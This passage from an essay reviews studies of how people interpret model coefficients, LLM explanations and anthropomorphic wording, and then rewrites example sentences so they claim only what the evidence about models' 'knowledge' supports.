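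Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who saw a model's coefficients were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them. For example, if a loan application lists a 30-year-old as having spent 60 years at the same address, the formula adds 30 points. A clerk who is busy checking that 0.5 × 60 is 30 may not notice that the 60 years must be an error.

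Even professional data scientists can misinterpret the coefficients and importance scores that a tool displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two popular tools for explaining models, one based on Shapley values and the other on models whose parts people can inspect directly. Many of the data scientists trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The study had no comparison group without the tools, so it can't show that they made anyone's decisions worse.

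More recent experiments have tested what people make of language models' explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures *false trust*, the share of answers that users judged correct but that were actually wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Users who saw the model's intermediate text judged 64.5% of its answers correct, and their false trust, the share of those accepted answers that were wrong, was 41.9%. Users who saw a summary of the text judged 58.5% correct, with false trust of 43.6%. The summaries did slightly more harm by this measure, but multiplying the two figures for each group shows that users accepted a wrong answer in slightly fewer of all cases with the summary (26%) than with the full text (27%).

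It is also hard to tell whether 42% is high without knowing how many answers were wrong. If half were wrong, someone who ignored the text and accepted answers at random would have a false trust of 50%. A comparison with users who see only the answer is more informative. Kambhampati and colleagues report such a comparison from their own group's work, where users couldn't check the answers. Intermediate text and summaries made users more willing to accept answers, including incorrect ones, but didn't help them choose which answers to trust.

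The type of explanation also affects trust. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, false trust was lowest when users saw points both for and against an answer, and very high when they saw only points in its favour. *Trust Me on This* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer. It measured how explanations changed which of two responses to the same question participants trusted, and they did not always trust the better one.

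People seem to do well when they can check an answer themselves. *ReTrace* (2025) compared three ways of displaying intermediate text, using easy questions with clear answers. Participants correctly judged whether the model was right in 17 of 18 cases with plain text, and in 16 and 17 of 18 with two graphical displays. The samples are too small to rank the displays, and there was no comparison group that didn't see the text, so we can't tell whether it helped. Some participants said the model's repeated self-checks made them doubt it more, so human-sounding text doesn't always increase trust.

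### How much harm do the words do?

These experiments tested the effect of showing people plausible text, but none tested the effect of calling that text "thinking", which is what critics object to. A direct test would show all participants the same text and answers, label the text "reasoning" for half of the participants and "intermediate output" for the other half, and compare how many wrong answers each group accepted.

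The nearest thing to such a test is an experiment by Michelle Cohn and colleagues, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), with 2,165 American participants. They interacted with a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system" and answered in text alone or in text and speech. Adding speech made participants see the system as more human-like and rate its information as more accurate. Saying "I" also made the information seem more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested. This is only indirect evidence about mental terms, because the experiment varied a pronoun rather than a verb like "believes".

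There is also reason to doubt that changing the words would have a large effect. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss a film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which triangles and a circle move around a screen. Viewers described pursuit, conflict and fear. Fluent conversation is a much stronger cue to a mind than a moving triangle. Freire and colleagues think a verb like "says" may encourage readers to imagine an intentional speaker, but they grant that the verb might strengthen this tendency rather than cause it.

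Mental words could still do harm that experiments on users would miss, by influencing what researchers decide to build. Kambhampati and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose intermediate text mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained a later version to write more readable text, and they say its answers became less accurate, with no measured improvement in the validity of the text. But people may want readable text for other reasons, such as monitoring, so the decision doesn't show that the word "reasoning" misled anyone. So far, the evidence that plausible explanations make people trust wrong answers is considerably better than the evidence that mental words do.

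### Denying a capacity because it isn't human

Caution about mental words can produce the opposite mistake. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term *anthropofabulation* for judging animals against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do, and people can judge machines the same way. Someone who denies that a language model has beliefs because rewording a question changes its answer should first find out how often rewording changes people's answers.

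In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two related errors in judging what a model can do. One is to overlook something incidental that prevents the model from showing its ability. For example, a model may fail an arithmetic problem when it has to answer immediately but solve it when it can write some text first, so a tester who tried only the first version would underestimate it. The other is to dismiss a capacity because the model's method differs from ours. A pocket calculator adds in binary, which hardly anyone does in their head, but it would be odd to deny that it can add.

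Readers of the maze experiments could easily make this second error. A model that writes a nonsensical record of its search and then gives the right path is not reasoning in the way the record suggests, but a reader who concluded that it couldn't solve mazes would be wrong. An unfamiliar method does matter if it leads to unfamiliar failures. When Kambhampati and colleagues gave a model trained on complicated mazes a grid with no walls, it failed, often after writing an extremely long record. Anyone relying on the model would need to know about this failure, which they couldn't learn from being told that its method is "not real reasoning."

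Avoiding mental words also has a drawback when they are the shortest accurate description, as McCarthy thought they sometimes were. Suppose a driver on a motorway says, "The satnav thinks we're on the side road." Her passengers immediately know why it is telling her to turn left at a junction that isn't there, and that it will stop once it gets a better signal. She could instead say that the device has stored a position on a parallel road and derives its instructions from that position, but this would take longer and tell them nothing more that they need.

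Her sentence works because the satnav stores a position, that position is wrong, and the instructions depend on it. "The satnav is determined to take us through town" is just as short, but it suggests the device would resist a change of plan, when she may only need to turn off a setting that avoids tolls.

### Three sentences rewritten

Often a sentence needs only a small change to match its evidence. Take this description of the lender's hand-set weights:

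> The formula cares twelve times as much about late payments as about a stable address.

The number twelve is a trade-off rate, which only makes sense with its units. A better version gives the units and keeps the author's purpose separate:

> One more late payment lowers an applicant's score by as many points as twelve more years at the same address would raise it. The credit manager who chose the weights wanted late payments to count heavily.

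If there is no evidence of what the credit manager wanted, the writer should leave out the second sentence.

A learned coefficient can mislead readers even when the sentence about it sounds like an ordinary finding. In the model of loan losses, the coefficient on phone calls was −0.22, which might lead someone to write:

> The model has discovered that borrowers who phone to ask for more time are good risks.

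The data support something quite different:

> Among borrowers with equally many late payments, those who phoned more often cost the lender less. Among all borrowers, they cost it more.

A writer who has seen only the coefficient can say that each extra call lowers the predicted loss if late payments stay the same, but not that calls are informative by themselves, since the number of calls could be a suppressor variable.

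Sentences about activations often credit a whole model with knowledge on the basis of one internal direction:

> Deep down, LLaMA-2-70B knows whether a Spanish translation is correct.

Marks and Tegmark's experiments support a narrower claim:

Researchers found a direction in LLaMA-2-70B's activations that separates true from false statements about cities. Moving the activations along this direction also changes whether the model labels Spanish translations as true or false.

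"Deep down" needs to be removed because it implies that the model's answers hide a more sincere opinion, which the experiments didn't test. It might be reasonable to restore "knows" if the same intervention also changed how the model translated the word in a letter and how it corrected a student's homework.
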